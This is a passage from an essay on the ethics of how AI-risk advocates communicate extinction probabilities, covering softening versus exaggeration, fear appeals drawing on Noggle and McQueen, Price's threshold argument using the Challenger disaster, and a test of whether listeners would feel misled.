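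Their best argument is about what happens when many people soften at once. They had often heard that they were in a minority and that most people in AI safety didn't want to stop, and they blamed this on colleagues who agreed with them only in private. They don't say how many colleagues did this. But suppose ten experts all believe the chance of extinction is 20%. Eight of them tell a senator 1%, to sound reasonable, and two say 20%. The average answer is 4.8%, and the two honest experts look like extremists.

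Each of the eight might defend their answer as a harmless adjustment, since one cautious expert among ten would hardly change the average. But together they have misinformed the senator about the whole field. Once the senator finds out, they will also have made it harder for an expert who really does believe 1% to be believed, because the senator will assume that the true figure is higher.

### Whether frightening people manipulates them

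An advocate who says "one in five" will frighten some listeners, and frightening people into agreement can look like another form of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists tactics that could reasonably be called manipulative, including drawing someone's attention to something they fear about an option and heightening that fear to change their mind.

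On an influential account by the philosopher Robert Noggle, manipulation is a kind of trickery, in which the manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something the manipulator would consider a mistake. By this standard, an advocate who puts the chance of dying from AI at 20% would manipulate listeners by making them feel certain to die, but not by making them as afraid as a one-in-five chance warrants. Softening can be manipulative for the same reason, if the advocate tries to keep people calmer than the advocate thinks the danger justifies. *Interpersonal Manipulation* rejects Noggle's account, which does seem incomplete, since it's possible to manipulate people by nagging them without tricking them.

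The political theorist Alison McQueen (2018) defends frightening messages about the climate in *The Wages of Fear?* She defines fearmongering as arousing fear where a rational person would feel none. In her example, murder stories on American network news rose by 600% in the 1990s while violent crime was falling, and viewers came to overestimate the danger. But she argues that people tend to ignore or underestimate the danger of climate change, so a frightening message can bring their beliefs closer to the evidence.

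This defence works for AI only if the speaker is right about the danger, or at least has good reason to think so. Someone who considers the risk of extinction negligible will regard even a sincere estimate of one in five as fearmongering. But they should call it a mistake rather than a deception unless they think the advocate doesn't believe it.

Critics also say that fearful politics shuts down debate, as Senator Joseph McCarthy did when he gave Americans a choice between destruction by communists and obedience to the security state. McQueen replies that a speaker can describe one threat and several ways to avert it, and let people argue over which is best. An AI advocate could mention a treaty, limits on computing power and compulsory safety tests. But some advocates think that only a ban would work, and they would mislead people by recommending the tests as an equal alternative just to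 seem open-minded. They can say that they favor a ban and explain why other people prefer other measures.

She concedes in a footnote that an accurate but frightening message might also be manipulative, since some philosophers think that any influence which bypasses a person's reasoning is. A film of a burning city, for example, could frighten people without giving them a reason to think that the city will burn. She suggests that manipulation might not always be wrong, since people who refuse to take responsibility for climate change may have made themselves fair targets, though she doesn't defend this view. It would be even harder to defend for AI, because the general public isn't building superintelligence, whereas many of the people who hear climate warnings contribute to the problem by driving and flying.

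McQueen draws on Aristotle to describe a better kind of fear, one that makes people deliberate. Aristotle thought this fear required some hope of being saved, because nobody deliberates about hopeless things. This agrees with the evidence on fear and remedies, and it also gives an ethical reason to mention a remedy, since a frightened person who sees several options is better able to choose between them.

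She ends by asking how much misrepresentation would be acceptable if it motivated people better than accuracy did. The economist Thomas Schelling had suggested that climate communicators might have to exaggerate. An AI advocate who rejects exaggeration on principle, as most would, needs to explain why the same principle doesn't rule out softening.

### How likely a disaster must be before it deserves a warning

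People can't be entitled to hear about every conceivable disaster, or the warnings would never stop. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) proposes that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. The philosopher Huw Price wrote the article because he thought *Nature*'s editorial against talk of an AI doomsday had overlooked this.

Some mistakes are worse than others, and sensible institutions take that into account. Emergency rooms treat many people for heart attacks they turn out not to be having, because missing a real one is worse. Criminal courts err in the other direction and let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse. Price thinks the burden of proof should fall on those who want to set aside the danger of AI.

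His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. The day before, engineers at the company that supplied the seals in its booster rockets had argued for hours that it was too cold to launch. Their managers agreed at first, then overruled them after NASA officials objected. NASA's management said it aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the real risk was about one in 100.

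Price uses commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity. Our advocate's 20% is two million times that limit. Scaling the acceptable risk in strict proportion to the number of deaths would be a mistake, because NASA's target for seven people would become about one in 114 trillion for eight billion people, and no one could show that any new technology was that safe.

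Price admits that, as in Pascal's mugging, a big enough disaster could outweigh any doubt, but he answers that the probabilities people give for AI are far from tiny. This is a good answer for someone who puts the probability at 20%, or even 1%, but it doesn't help someone who puts it at one in a million, which is still above the aviation limit.

But Price's rule is about taking a risk seriously, which doesn't always mean announcing it. An airline that finds a fault with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a crash should fix it, but needn't tell the passengers. If the chance were one in five, passengers would be entitled to know before boarding. The point at which the public should be told lies somewhere between these odds, and Price gives no formula for finding it.

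Advocates should probably be willing to speak up about a less likely danger when they are less confident that someone competent is dealing with it. Passengers can leave a minor fault to engineers and regulators. When Price was writing, AI had no institutions comparable to those that were supposed to protect the shuttle's crew, so he thought the responsibility fell on anyone able to influence the discussion. Being willing to speak up at a low probability doesn't justify overstating it, though.

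### Imagining that the listener finds out

A speaker can test a statement by asking whether the listener would feel misled on later learning exactly what the speaker believed. The test applies even if the listener will never find out. It catches misleading truths as well as lies, and exaggeration as well as softening. Someone who gave up a career after hearing "everyone will die" would have good reason to complain on learning that the speaker had thought survival four times as likely as extinction.

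Understating the odds is the clearest case of dishonest softening. If an advocate thinks the chance is one in five but says only that it is "small," or only that researchers say 5%, a listener who later learned the advocate's own estimate would feel misled.

Whether weaker wording is dishonest depends on why the speaker chose it. A listener would probably feel misled if the speaker used "catastrophe" to mean "everyone dies", but not if the speaker feared a range of outcomes.

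When an advocate campaigns on a lesser harm instead, whether the same leaflet is dishonest can depend on how the advocate uses the support it wins. Suppose a parent signs a petition for age checks on chatbots and then learns that the organiser mainly fears extinction. If the organiser used the petition only to get age checks, the parent got what they signed for and might not mind. But if the organiser used it to tell senators that 50,000 parents wanted to halt AI development, the parent would be right to be angry.

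Leaving out extinction is harmless when nobody would expect to hear about it, as in a training session on hospital software. But in a lecture on where AI is heading, the audience would expect a speaker who thinks there's a 20% chance that everyone dies to say so. Most conversations fall between these two cases, and the speaker has to guess what the listener is assuming.

Postponing the subject is the hardest form of softening to judge. A teacher who says in the first class that there is a much worse danger, which the course will cover in week three, misleads nobody. A campaign that waits a year without giving any such notice misleads the people who leave after six months. Those who stay may disagree about the delay. Some may think they should have been told at the start, while others may be glad the campaign waited because they wouldn't have listened earlier. Even those who are glad, and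 forgive the advocate, were misled for a year.

Listeners' feelings can also be a poor guide to whether a speaker was dishonest. Someone who was told that everyone would die may be too relieved to resent the exaggeration when they learn that the speaker thought it only 20% likely. Someone who thinks extinction is absurd may not care what the speaker was hiding. Others may feel deceived even though they had no reason to expect disclosure. It helps to ask whether a reasonable listener would realise that they had formed a false belief about the danger or the speaker's reasons, and whether the speaker could have foreseen this. But speakers are likely to answer in their own favour.

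The test also doesn't settle what a group should say. A reader who learned that some of the AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* expected extinction might feel misled, or might already have assumed that the statement contained only what all of them could accept. Any signatory worried about misleading readers could say more under their own name.
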